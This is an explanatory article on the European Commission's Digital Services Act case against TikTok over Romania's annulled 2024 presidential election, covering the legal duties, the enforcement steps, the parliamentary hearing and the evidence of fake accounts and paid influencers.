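# The EU's Digital Services Act case against TikTok over Romania's 2024 presidential election

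## The 2024 election, TikTok's feed and the Digital Services Act

On 17 December 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, opened formal proceedings against the video platform TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA). This EU law sets duties for online platforms, with extra duties for the largest ones. The Commission suspected that TikTok had failed to assess and limit the risks its service posed to elections, notably Romania's presidential election the previous month.

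Public debate about the case often conflates three questions: whether accounts coordinated to promote a candidate, whether Russia was behind them, and whether TikTok breached its own legal duties. The answer to one does not settle the others. Under the DSA, the Commission rules only on TikTok's conduct.

### The election and its annulment

Romanians elect their president directly. A candidate wins outright with the votes of more than half of all registered voters; otherwise, the top two candidates meet in a second round two weeks later. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent few people had heard of before the campaign, came first. The national news agency Agerpres' report on the full count, *PresidentialElection2024/AEP announces vote count completed* (2024), gives him 2,120,404 votes, or 22.94%. Elena Lasconi of the Save Romania Union took 19.18% and the Social Democratic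 prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, took 19.15%. Lasconi qualified for the second round by 2,742 votes.

According to Romania Insider (2024), pollsters rarely covered him, or found little support when they did. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *A double surprise in Romania* puts his best recent score at 9%. His result was far higher, but surveys that mostly left him out can't show when or why his support grew.

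On 2 December the Constitutional Court validated the result, seeing no evidence of significant irregularities. Two days later the authorities declassified intelligence notes alleging coordinated manipulation on social media. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, the court's *Press release, 6 December 2024* (2024) announced a unanimous decision to annul the entire electoral process and restart it.

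*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons. The judges held that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage through the misuse of social media algorithms, and that material promoting him lacked the labels Romanian law requires on election advertising. They also cited his declared campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the intelligence notes. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) points out that these are all matters of Romanian electoral law. A ruling that someone misused a platform's algorithms doesn't settle whether the platform took reasonable care to prevent it.

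The annulment drew heavy criticism. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called it unprecedented in European constitutional history and deeply concerning in a state under the rule of law. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that courts that annul elections on their own initiative need a clear legal basis, concrete evidence and procedural guarantees. Georgescu challenged the annulment at the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his case as inadmissible in March 2025.

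Romania held the election again on 4 and 18 May 2025, without Georgescu. The electoral bureau rejected his candidacy, citing the annulment ruling, and the Constitutional Court upheld the rejection. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won the first round with 40.96%. The independent Nicușor Dan beat him in the second by 53.60% to 46.40%, according to the final report of ODIHR's international election observers, *Romania Repeat Presidential Election 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025).

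### How a feed ranks videos by predicted interest

Romania has some 18 million registered voters, and TikTok had about 8.5 million adult users there in early 2025, according to an estimate that ODIHR cites. What those users see depends largely on the app's For You feed, where software called a recommender system chooses and ranks videos for each person.

The older kind of social media feed consists of posts from accounts that a user has chosen to follow, often with the newest on top. A politician with 2,000 followers reaches about 2,000 people there, unless some of them pass the post on. A feed ranked by predicted interest has no such limit. For each user the software takes a pool of possible videos and estimates how likely that person is to watch each one to the end, like it, comment on it or share it. It combines the estimates into a score and shows the videos that score highest. In a much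 simplified form:

score = a × P(watches to the end) + b × P(shares) + c × P(comments) + d × P(likes)

Here P is an estimated probability, and the weights a to d reflect how much the company values each reaction. TikTok's actual formula is more complicated, and its exact weights are not public. The estimates are based on the user's past behaviour and how other people reacted to the same video. An unknown candidate can therefore reach a very large audience without first building a following.

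It also gives people a reason to fake reactions. Suppose the system tries out a new video on 500 people and 25 of them like it, a rate of 5%. Someone with 100 accounts then has them all view and like the video. The rate rises to 125 in 600, or about 21%, and a system that treated those reactions as genuine would show the video to many more people. Some of those people will genuinely like it, and after a while the video's real popularity is hard to separate from the effect of the fake likes. Fake comments and shares work the same way. Platforms look for such accounts and discount them, so whoever runs them has to make them look like ordinary users.

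This is usually called coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means that accounts act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Supporters who openly post a campaign's material at its request are also coordinated, but they don't meet this definition because they aren't pretending to be anyone else.

Albert reports an experiment in which the campaign group Global Witness found that the For You feed gave Georgescu markedly more exposure than Lasconi. He leaves open how much of the difference came from malign actors and how much from ordinary users. The experiment cannot separate the two because it measured what the feed showed, and a ranking system of this kind can produce the same result from real enthusiasm as from fake enthusiasm it has failed to detect.

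### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The duties at issue apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or roughly a tenth of its population. TikTok is one of them. As worded, the duties do not make TikTok answerable for the election result, although much of the commentary on the case assumes that they do.

Article 34(1), in the final text released by the Council of the European Union (2022), obliges such a platform to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU, meaning risks to society that stem from the design or functioning of the service or from how people use it. The platform must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Every assessment must cover the kinds of risk listed in the article, including "any actual or foreseeable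 negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes".

Article 34(2) requires the platform to consider how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising systems, data practices and terms of use (including their enforcement) affect each risk. The platform must also analyse the effect of intentional manipulation, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service"; the law's preamble gives fake accounts and bots as examples. It must also account for regional and linguistic aspects, so an assessment that treated the EU as a single audience and overlooked a Romanian election could be challenged on that ground alone.

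Article 35(1) requires the platform to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" fitted to the risks it has identified, with particular regard to the measures' impact on fundamental rights. These may include testing and adapting its recommender system, changing how it presents advertisements, or putting more resources into moderation and detecting risks. The preamble adds that measures should suit the company's economic capacity and avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of the service, with special consideration for freedom of expression, and neither the article nor the preamble instructs platforms to delete lawful political videos.

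These provisions do not mention foreign states. A platform can breach Article 34 by neglecting a foreseeable risk, even if that risk never materialises, and it can breach Article 35 by leaving its feed open to fake engagement, whether the buyer is in Russia or Romania. The Commission could therefore find against TikTok without proving a Russian operation or any other foreign interference.

Proof that someone manipulated the vote would make it more urgent to examine TikTok's precautions, but the Commission would still have to show what was wrong with them. The DSA's duties here are duties of care, and they do not require a platform to guarantee a clean election. A company could study the risk properly, adopt sensible defences and still be defeated by a new tactic. The manipulation might also have run largely through other services. Albert cites investigations that found coordinated campaigns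 aimed at Romanians on Meta's platforms and a command hub for Georgescu's volunteers on Telegram, a messaging service that the DSA's rules for the largest platforms did not cover at the time.

It is hard to say how much care the DSA requires of a platform. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the list of systemic risks as broad and ambiguous, and there is no numerical standard for how many fake accounts a diligent platform may miss. The DSA requires a yearly independent audit, but Albert recounts that KPMG, TikTok's auditor, declined to give an opinion on the company's risk management because it lacked the criteria behind the Commission's open proceedings. ODIHR goes further and says that neither EU nor Romanian law gives platforms clearly defined or enforceable obligations to oversee campaign content in a timely and transparent way. Calling the obligations in Articles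 34 and 35 unenforceable seems too harsh, given the fines attached to them, but the complaint that they are not clearly defined is harder to answer.

### From a request for information to a decision

A DSA case usually begins with a request for information, a formal demand that the platform answer questions or hand over documents. The Commission can send one before it opens proceedings. Whether the request is simple or made by binding decision, a platform that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover.

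The Commission can also issue a retention order, requiring the platform to preserve documents and data that an investigation may need. This matters for a recommender system because the company constantly changes the software and its data, and investigators may want to reconstruct what the system did in a particular week. To obtain the preserved material, the Commission sends a further request.

The Commission may open formal proceedings if it suspects a breach. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Digital Services Act* (2024) calls this step a legal requirement for further enforcement. Investigators can then keep gathering evidence through more requests, interviews, inspections of company premises and access to algorithms. The Commission can order interim measures, such as changes to a recommender system, based on an apparent breach if users face an urgent risk of serious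 damage. The European Commission's announcement of the TikTok case, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), states that opening proceedings does not prejudge their outcome.

Before ruling against a platform, the Commission must send it preliminary findings that set out the suspected breach and the measures the Commission thinks would fix it. Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* explains, in connection with another case, that the platform may then inspect the case file, reply in writing and take remedial steps. A board of national regulators also gives its view. By June 2026, the Commission had issued 13 sets of preliminary findings against various platforms under the DSA, according to *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions* (Newman and Brandstätter, 2026).

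A case can end without a ruling that the platform broke the law. The company may offer commitments at any point during the proceedings, and if the Commission considers them adequate, it can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the company supplied misleading information, or if the facts change materially. TikTok settled a separate case about its TikTok Lite app this way in August 2024, less than four months after the Commission opened it. The Commission also closes an investigation if the evidence doesn't support its suspicion.

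Otherwise the Commission adopts a non-compliance decision, which orders the platform to correct the breach. For a breach of Articles 34 or 35, the platform must also draw up an action plan and submit to an independent audit of how it carries the plan out. If the breach was intentional or negligent, the Commission may also fine the provider up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Lupu (2026), in *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, puts TikTok's maximum fine near two billion dollars. This implies a turnover of about 33 billion dollars, but Lupu gives no turnover figure, so the estimate is a rough guide at best. If the platform still does not comply, the Commission can charge it a further 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The platform can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court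 of Justice of the European Union.

The DSA sets no deadline for any of this, but the power to fine lapses five years after the infringement ends. Each new investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court challenge suspends it. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2025), answering for the Commission in *Parliamentary question*, said that the findings of ongoing investigations remain confidential.

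### Who decides what in Brussels and Bucharest

Only the Commission enforces Articles 34 and 35, so no Romanian authority can fine TikTok under them. Every member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the DSA. Romania's is the communications regulator, ANCOM. If ANCOM suspects that a very large platform has broken either article, it can send the Commission a reasoned request to look into the matter. It can also pass on evidence and organise meetings with the platforms. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, assists the Commission in the TikTok case because TikTok has its EU base there.

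The National Audiovisual Council (CNA) oversees Romanian radio and television and has also flagged online content to platforms. Two days after the first round, CNA, not ANCOM, asked the Commission to investigate TikTok.

Whether Romania should have acted sooner is still disputed. Lupu lists countries that sought round tables with the platforms before their own 2024 votes, including Slovakia, Austria and Ireland. Romania held its first on 29 November, after Georgescu had won the first round. ANCOM replies that the DSA neither requires a state to request such a meeting nor sets out a procedure for requesting one. A Commission spokesperson said the meetings were at the national coordinators' discretion, which supports ANCOM on the law but leaves its judgement open to criticism. Neither position helps TikTok much, because its duty to assess election risks did not depend on an invitation from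 Romania.

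## From the first round to formal proceedings, November to December 2024

On 2 October 2024, before Romania voted, the Commission sent TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat requests for information about the design of their recommender systems. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the Commission also asked TikTok how it kept malicious actors from manipulating the service, and how it reduced risks to elections, media pluralism and civic discourse that its recommender system might amplify. The answers were due by 15 November, nine days before the first round. These questions made it hard for TikTok to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The Commission had also seen the danger, but it did not send its next formal request until five days after the vote.

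The European Commission describes election round tables, where platforms and authorities go through the expected risks, as a standard tool under the DSA. Lupu reports that Slovakia took part in one on 26 February 2024, before its presidential election. He dates Luxembourg's requests to 7 March and 7 May, Slovenia's to 21 March, Austria's to 30 August and Ireland's to 13 November. Romania made no such request before 24 November. The law did not require one, as ANCOM (2025) points out in its defence, but ANCOM did organise a round table on 3 March 2025, two months before the repeat election.

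Some Romanians blamed regulators as well as TikTok from the start. Albert cites an open letter of 26 November in which 21 civil society organisations criticised TikTok, and also criticised the Commission and ANCOM for failing to engage with platforms early or openly enough. The signatories accused the national authorities of ignoring the DSA in haphazard attempts to restrict online speech.

### Bucharest complains and TikTok answers

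CNA sent the Commission its request for a formal investigation that day, and ANCOM complained publicly. ANCOM said that the electoral authority had notified TikTok of irregularities involving illegal content during the campaign, and that TikTok "did not act promptly" (Stieffatre, *Romania asks European Commission to investigate TikTok’s role in elections*, Agence Europe). A Commission spokesman confirmed receiving the request and said only that the Commission could open proceedings if the evidence led it to suspect an infringement.

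ANCOM's published complaint did not describe the content. The Constitutional Court later included campaign material without the labels that Romanian law requires among its reasons for annulling the vote. TikTok bans political advertising, whether the money would go to the company or to a user who promotes a candidate, but it can't see payments made outside the app. In a statement of 6 December, TikTok (2024) said that it removes unmarked paid content in response to evidence-based requests, or to credible information from the competent regulators. Because this safeguard relies on notices from the authorities, a slow response to them matters a good deal.

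In the same statement, TikTok said it had responded promptly to the authorities' requests about content. Neither side said when the notices arrived and when the videos came down, so their public statements don't show who was right. Radio Moldova's *TikTok executives questioned by EU over Romanian election concerns* reported a separate complaint from the Romanian MEP Maria Grapini, who said TikTok had refused a request from Bucharest for information.

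On 27 November TikTok (2024) wrote to the Romanian authorities in its own defence. Jakub Olek, who signed the letter as TikTok's director of government relations for the region, wrote that from September to November the company had removed more than 66,000 fake accounts, 7 million fake likes and 10 million fake followers, and had blocked another 40 million fake likes before they took effect. He wrote that TikTok had found no evidence of a "Covert Influence Operation" around the presidential election in recent weeks, "nor evidence of foreign influence". TikTok uses the first term to mean, roughly, coordinated inauthentic behaviour with a political aim. Olek also said that TikTok's investigations had found nothing to support an allegation that 5,000 fake accounts had interfered in the election.

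TikTok repeated the first of those denials to Agerpres on Thursday 28 November. The next day, according to its later account to the European Parliament, it broke up two covert networks aimed at Romanian users, one of which was promoting Georgescu. The denial may have been accurate when Olek signed it, three days after the first round, but it meant only that TikTok had not yet found such an operation.

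By 6 December, TikTok said it had removed more than 115,000 fake accounts since September. If it counted the same way in Olek's letter, about two fifths of those removals came in the nine days after the letter. This suggests that much of the cleanup happened after the first round, though it isn't clear from the totals how many of the accounts had anything to do with politics.

### The round table and the request of 29 November

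By the end of that week, Romania's Supreme Council of National Defence had accused TikTok of giving one candidate "massive exposure" through preferential treatment, Eunews reported. The accusation implies that the company itself favoured Georgescu, which would be more serious than carelessness.

The Commission held the round table on Romania's elections online on Friday 29 November. The European Commission's *Commission, online platforms and civil society increase monitoring during Romanian elections* (2024) lists TikTok, Meta, Google, Microsoft and X among the participants, along with ANCOM, other state authorities and civil society groups. The Commission asked all the platforms to share their risk assessments and countermeasures for both rounds of the presidential election, the first of which had already taken place, and for the parliamentary election two days later.

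TikTok alone received a new request for information that day. According to the European Commission's *Commission sends additional request for information to TikTok* (2024), it had to explain in detail how it had assessed and reduced the risk of fake or automated accounts exploiting the platform, and any risks from its recommender systems. The Commission also asked what TikTok was doing to let outsiders scrutinise the platform and access its public data. It set a deadline of 13 December, five days after the second round planned for 8 December, so the answers could do little to protect that vote, though they could be used in a later case.

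### The hearing of 3 December

The European Parliament can't enforce the DSA, but its committees can question companies in public. Dan Nica, who led the Romanian Social Democrats in the Parliament, pressed for a hearing. His party's candidate, Ciolacu, had just missed the second round. The internal market committee called TikTok to a hearing on Tuesday 3 December.

Valérie Hayer, leader of the liberal Renew group, wanted TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, to attend the hearing. He declined, according to Morucci (2024) in *Romania’s elections “TikTokgate” continues*. Agence Europe's *After an initial refusal in July, five European Parliament committee Chairs reiterated* (2023) reports that Chew had also turned down an invitation the year before. TikTok sent Caroline Greer, its director of public policy and government relations, and Brie Pegum, its global head of product, authenticity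 and transparency. On the day of the hearing, Hayer wrote to the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, asking her to summon Chew.

Pegum told the committee about the two networks that TikTok had disrupted the previous Friday. The one backing Georgescu had only 1,781 followers, according to *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. In its statement of 6 December, TikTok said this network had 78 accounts, and that the other had 12 accounts with 1,704 followers and promoted Mircea Geoană, another independent candidate. It assessed that people in Romania ran both networks.

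According to Radio Romania International's *TikTok management at EP hearing* (2024), Pegum said that the pro-Georgescu network had far fewer followers than networks supporting other candidates. The published figures for the two networks contradict this, as Georgescu's had slightly more followers. Follower counts are also a poor measure of a fake network's effect, because 78 accounts that like and comment on other people's videos can affect the ranking without having any followers.

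The networks did not account for all the suspicious activity that reporters had found. The Associated Press described an account that posted only Georgescu videos and had 1.7 million likes on the night the polls closed. It disappeared the next day. TikTok said the account was one of more than 150 impersonating Georgescu that it had removed, along with more than 650 impersonating other candidates. Those numbers support TikTok's claim that it enforced its rules against all sides, but they don't explain why such a popular account stayed up until after the vote.

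Pegum said that TikTok had identified all the presidential candidates in its system and made no distinction between independents and party candidates. TikTok later said it had classified every candidate's account as political, which restricted features such as monetisation. If so, this answers the charge that TikTok gave Georgescu's own account a more lenient status. The classification doesn't establish how often the feed showed his videos, and it didn't cover the accounts of fans, paid influencers or impersonators.

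Greer said TikTok had applied its "global playbook" with local staff, worked with a fact-checking group, and met political parties and the electoral authority before the vote. The company had 95 Romanian-speaking moderators, about one for every 85,000 of the 8.1 million Romanian users it reported. TikTok calls this the largest such team of any platform in the country, both in absolute terms and relative to its number of users. It may well have been better staffed than its competitors, but that doesn't establish that 95 moderators were enough.

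One of the two executives also said that TikTok saw only what happened on its own platform and knew nothing of the candidates' finances or their activities elsewhere. Three days later, TikTok said in a written statement that it looked closely at activity off the platform and took account of context from other services. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a company may study public Telegram channels without having access to a candidate's bank records. But the MEPs were asking how much TikTok could have noticed, and the testimony suggested less than the statement did.

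According to Stieffatre's *MEPs “exasperated” by TikTok’s “empty” responses following abuses observed during Romanian elections*, Pegum admitted that a network TikTok had earlier linked to the Russian outlet Sputnik had reappeared on the platform. TikTok later said that in November it had removed 11 accounts that targeted Romanian and Moldovan audiences and that it believed were associated with Sputnik. It did not say that they had promoted Georgescu or any other candidate. Olek's denial of foreign influence referred specifically to the presidential election, so the Sputnik accounts don't strictly contradict it, but his letter gave no indication that they existed.

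Most of the MEPs who spoke were unimpressed. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, asked how TikTok reinforced its systems before an election and how many of its staff understood the situation in Romania. Katarina Barley, a German Social Democrat, asked how it identified bots. Kroet reports in *Lawmakers keep TikTok on watch after clashes over role in Romanian election* that Laura Ballarín of Spain complained of "zero self-criticism" and said TikTok had not responded to a request to publish its manuals for moderators. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari said she had had enough of TikTok's "empty promises". Dirk Gotink of the Netherlands compared Greer and Pegum to firefighters sent by TikTok after it had let the fire burn for weeks, and asked what all its moderators had been doing during the campaign.

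Morucci reports that some far-right speakers defended TikTok, arguing that election results simply express the will of the citizens. That is a fair objection to blaming the platform for the outcome, but it doesn't address Geese's and Barley's questions, which were about precautions. Rita Wezenbeek, the Commission director responsible for enforcement against platforms, closed the discussion by saying the Commission had to finish assessing the matter before it could take a position.

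### The order to preserve evidence

The authorities in Bucharest declassified the intelligence notes the next day, and on 5 December the Commission issued a retention order. TikTok had to "freeze and preserve" data on actual or foreseeable systemic risks that its service could pose to electoral processes and civic discourse in the EU. The Commission's announcement specifies three sets of documents and information:

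- those on the design and functioning of its recommender systems;
- those on how it addresses the risk of intentional manipulation through coordinated inauthentic use;
- those on any systematic breach of its own ban on using monetisation features to promote political content.

The order covered national elections in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. This included Germany's federal election in February but not Romania's repeat election in May 2025. The Commission did not cite a specific article in its announcement, but the power to make a platform retain documents is in Article 72 of the DSA, which deals with monitoring compliance.

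The order required TikTok only to keep the material, although Euronews (2024) described it as requiring TikTok to hand over data. The Commission said that the order followed information it had received about the elections, including the declassified material "pointing to foreign interference from Russia". Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen spoke the same day of emerging evidence of systematic inauthentic activity. The Commission said it had not yet taken a position on whether TikTok had broken the law, but it did not expressly reserve judgement on coordination or Russian involvement.

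On 6 December, the day of the annulment, the national Digital Services Coordinators met the Commission in an extraordinary session of their board. The European Commission's *Ad hoc Meeting of the European Board for Digital Services* (2024) records that they discussed TikTok's obligations in light of the declassified documents, and that the Commission had also sent the company an urgent request for information about those documents. They also discussed signs that accounts in other member states had targeted Romanians living abroad, a problem that no single national regulator could deal with alone.

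The Commission also noted that rules on campaign silence before a vote typically bind parties and candidates, and that national authorities, rather than TikTok, should enforce them. National authorities can also order platforms to remove illegal content or supply information about particular accounts. In election guidelines it had issued under the DSA, the Commission said that platforms should know each country's campaign periods and procedures well enough to design their precautions around them.

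### What the Commission decided to investigate

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 17 December, four days after TikTok's deadline for answering the November request. The proceedings cover TikTok's recommender systems, in particular the risks from coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation. They also cover its policies on political advertisements and paid-for political content.

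The first strand requires the Commission to examine how well TikTok's ranking system withstood fake engagement. The second concerns a ban that TikTok already had. Albert points to evidence that paid Romanian influencers got round it, and if they did, the question is whether TikTok's means of detecting them were adequate. The retention order had already covered both subjects, as it included documents on the recommender system and breaches of the monetisation rules. Outside scrutiny and access to data, which the Commission had asked about in November, did not become a separate strand, perhaps because the Commission's February 2024 investigation of TikTok already covered researchers' access to data.

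In both strands, the Commission suspects that TikTok failed to deal diligently with risks arising from the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections. Greer's testimony about the global playbook and the 95 moderators is directly relevant to this suspicion. A team that reads Romanian can judge what a video says, but to catch an illegal campaign video it must also know which labels Romanian law requires and when campaigning has to stop. The number of moderators alone does not show whether they knew this.

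The European Commission said it based its decision on the declassified Romanian intelligence reports, third-party reports, TikTok's risk assessments for 2023 and 2024, its replies to the requests for information, and internal company documents. The intelligence reports attracted most of the public attention, but they describe what others did on TikTok. The company's own documents matter more for establishing a breach of Articles 34 and 35, because they can show what risks TikTok expected and what it did about them.

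Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke of "serious indications that foreign actors interfered" in the election by using TikTok, and said the Commission was investigating whether TikTok had failed to tackle such risks. The two strands of the case, as the Commission defined them, apply equally to manipulation organised and paid for inside Romania, though anyone who read only her statement would think the case was about Russia.

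### Why TikTok, and by what standard?

TikTok replied that it had protected its platform in more than 150 elections worldwide and was addressing industry-wide challenges, according to Proto Thema. Three days after the case opened, Albert partly agreed with the second point, arguing that the evidence indicated failures across platforms and that targeting TikTok so prominently showed how politics can shape enforcement priorities. The influence campaigns he cites on Meta's services also showed signs of coordination with other platforms, including through Google's advertising system. On Telegram, organisers told Georgescu's volunteers to personalise the material before posting it, which helped it get past filters for repetitive content.

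The Commission also questioned YouTube and Snapchat in October and asked every platform at the round table for its risk assessment. But only TikTok received the retention order and faced formal proceedings over Romania. TikTok's popularity in the country is an obvious reason, and Albert accepts that the evidence indicated shortcomings in its risk management. His complaint is a good criticism of the Commission's priorities, but it would not help TikTok much as a defence, because Meta's failures do not reduce TikTok's own duties.

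His other, more fundamental criticism is that nobody had established what adequate management of election risks looks like, or where the Commission could lawfully draw the line. His example is KPMG's refusal to give an audit opinion without documents "explaining the reasons for and/or benchmarks/criteria underlying the formal proceedings". KPMG presumably meant the proceedings of February 2024, since the election case was only days old when Albert wrote, so its refusal was not a judgment on what TikTok did in Romania. But it does show that the arrangement is circular, because the law requires an independent auditor to check a platform's diligence while the auditor waits for the Commission to define diligence.

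The Commission could judge TikTok's conduct against the Commission's own election guidelines, though these are guidance and leave platforms to design their own measures. It could also use TikTok's assessment of the risk. Albert notes that TikTok declared election misinformation a "Tier 1" priority in its 2023 risk report, and investigators can ask whether its staffing and detection in Romania matched that description. It is easier to prove whether TikTok acted consistently with its assessment than whether it did enough, but a company that rated the risk low and did little would also pass the consistency test.

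KPMG (2026) found that the Commission's investigations still constrained auditors' overall conclusions in the second year of DSA audits, after the Romanian election, although the share of positive opinions across platforms had risen from 72% in the first year to 79%. In November 2026 the Commission was consulting on a revision of its election guidelines, according to Curierul Național's *ANCOM* (2026).

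## What the evidence of manipulation shows, December 2024 to 2026

Almost every later claim about TikTok and the Romanian vote goes back to the intelligence notes that President Klaus Iohannis declassified on 4 December 2024. *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), from the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), is the most detailed on TikTok. In its five pages, the SRI mixes information that TikTok had given the authorities with assertions for which the SRI gives no evidence.

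### The 25,000 accounts

SRI describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts tied directly to Georgescu's campaign. It says that 797 of them were created in 2016 and did almost nothing until 11 November 2024, two weeks before the vote, when the whole network became very active. Each account had its own IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. SRI treats this as a sign of a sophisticated operation, but 25,000 unconnected supporters would also have had separate addresses. SRI must be relying on other evidence to link the accounts, and it doesn't say what that evidence is.

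The 2016 date immediately raised questions because TikTok did not yet exist under that name. SRI replied that the app had launched in China in September 2016 as "A.me" and that people elsewhere could have reached it through a VPN, according to Lupășteanu (2024), in *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network*. That makes the date possible, but *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece in Brussels Signal, still listed the 797 accounts among the oddities in what it presented as thin evidence.

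The firmer, much smaller numbers in the note came from TikTok, which briefed the authorities on 28 November. TikTok had found 1,183 accounts that put the hashtag #CG11 on every video they posted. It judged that 76 of these existed only to promote Georgescu and linked most of the others to real people posting of their own accord. Another 83 accounts had left 2,912 comments combining his name with a set string of emojis. Many of these people took instructions from a Telegram channel, @propagatorcg, which had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later.

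Much of the coordination was among volunteers posting openly, which does not count as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The channel also gave advice on getting round TikTok's checks, which is harder to excuse.

The note also adds evidence to the November dispute over how quickly TikTok removed unlabelled campaign material. On 20 November the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu propaganda that lacked the legally required code identifying who was financially responsible for it. The electoral authority forwarded the order at 8:00 the next morning, and TikTok confirmed at 13:47 on 22 November, just under 30 hours later, that it had blocked the posts in Romania. SRI says later checks found the material still available to Romanians on election day. If so, the block's ineffectiveness was a bigger problem than TikTok's speed. The posts also stayed visible abroad, where many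 Romanians vote.

### How comments could lift a video

To use the feed as SRI describes, organisers first need videos that TikTok won't recognise as copies, because it keeps unoriginal material out of the For You feed. This step is well documented. The Telegram channel told volunteers to screen-record the clips and alter them, and *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) found similar instructions in the channel's archive.

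Volunteers and fake accounts also posted comments with Georgescu's name and the agreed tags and emojis under videos that were already popular, including those of rival candidates. The evidence for this is also good, because TikTok later removed thousands of accounts that had done little else. Šlerka reports that Romanian prosecutors attribute more than 2.1 million comments to a network of over 20,000 accounts, or roughly 100 comments each.

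According to VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), the ranking software counted the comments as interest, treated Georgescu as a rising topic and showed videos about him to people who had never looked for him. This is an inference, because VIGINUM, the French state agency that tracks foreign digital interference, had no ranking data from inside TikTok and relied mainly on the declassified notes, press investigations and TikTok's statements.

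The best support for the inference is a test by the Romanian outlet Recorder, which VIGINUM cites. Recorder used a few thousand fake accounts to give a TikTok account a million views and thousands of comments, and the feed soon began suggesting it to real users. The test found an effect on what other people saw, but it doesn't show how large that effect was for Georgescu in November. Šlerka's newsroom bought 1,000 likes for a cat video for less than three euros, and they arrived within ten minutes. That test shows only that fake likes were cheap and got past TikTok's defences for a while.

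Nobody disputes that many real users then liked and shared the videos. How many would have seen them anyway is unknown.

### Who paid the influencers

TikTok confirmed to the authorities that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer who used the name "bogpr", paid $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November to users who were promoting Georgescu. SRI puts his total donations above one million euros. In 2025 prosecutors charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery. They put his TikTok gifts between March 2024 and January 2025 at $879,521, plus smaller transfers outside the app.

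During a live broadcast, viewers can buy coins and spend them on virtual gifts, which the broadcaster converts back into money. According to Šlerka, the broadcaster receives only $30 to $50 of every $100. If that is right, and if Peșchir paid $381,000, TikTok kept between about $190,000 and $267,000. The company's restrictions on candidates' own accounts didn't prevent these payments, because the money went to other people. This may be the most awkward fact in the Commission's inquiry into paid political content, regardless of where Peșchir got his money.

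A separate campaign ran through FameUp, a Romanian marketplace where advertisers hire influencers. About 130 influencers, with some eight million followers in total, posted videos urging people to vote and describing the qualities of an ideal president, without naming a candidate. Accounts then filled the comments with messages saying that Georgescu was the man described. The interior ministry reported a rate of about 390 lei, or 78 euros, for an influencer with 20,000 followers. VIGINUM notes that most of the videos gave no indication that they were paid for.

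SRI had listed FameUp among the ways of financing Georgescu's promotion. The tax authority, ANAF, and journalists at Snoop then found that the public relations agency Kensington Communication had commissioned the campaign for the National Liberal Party (PNL), which had its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă. Kensington says it had asked for the hashtag #echilibrusiseriozitate ("balance and seriousness"), but that the influencers received #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and verticality") without its knowledge. It filed a criminal complaint against unknown persons. FameUp denies working for Georgescu or anyone supporting him.

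The finding that a rival party paid for the influencer videos greatly weakens the idea that Russia bought the campaign, but it doesn't explain the comments. Someone had accounts ready to write Georgescu's name under those videos, and Kensington's invoice does not show who. The finding is also unrelated to Peșchir's gifts.

### TikTok's count rises from 78 accounts to 27,217

While the authorities argued about the 25,000, TikTok kept finding networks of its own. In March 2025 it filed a report under the EU's disinformation code, a set of commitments that platforms sign. According to Lupășteanu (2025), in *TikTok report on Romania's presidential election*, TikTok counted six covert networks aimed specifically at Romanians that it had removed in 2024. Its earlier public updates describe them:

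| TikTok's monthly report | Accounts | Run from | What they promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 22 | Romania | Criticism of the government |
| November 2024 | 78 | Romania | Georgescu |
| November 2024 | 12 | Romania | Mircea Geoană |
| December 2024 | 21 | Romania | Nicolae Ciucă and the PNL |
| December 2024 | 68 | Moldova | Iurie Ciocan and the Social Democrats |
| December 2024 | 27,217 | Turkey | The nationalist party AUR and, less so, Georgescu |

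The last network was by far the largest. TikTok announced 4,453 of the network's accounts on 17 December, the day the Commission opened its case, and another 22,764 on 7 January 2025. (VIGINUM gives a total of 27,199, but TikTok's two figures add up to 27,217.) The accounts used invented identities, posted comments rather than videos and had about three followers each. TikTok concluded that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments, but said it did not know who or where the customer was. The description "run from Turkey" therefore refers only to where the seller operated.

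In *TikTok*, a commentary in a Romanian defence ministry publication, Luca (2025) objects that the company removed this network only after the first round and never explained why it hadn't acted earlier. The objection is fair, especially since on 14 November, ten days before the vote, TikTok had held a session for Romanian officials on disrupting covert influence operations.

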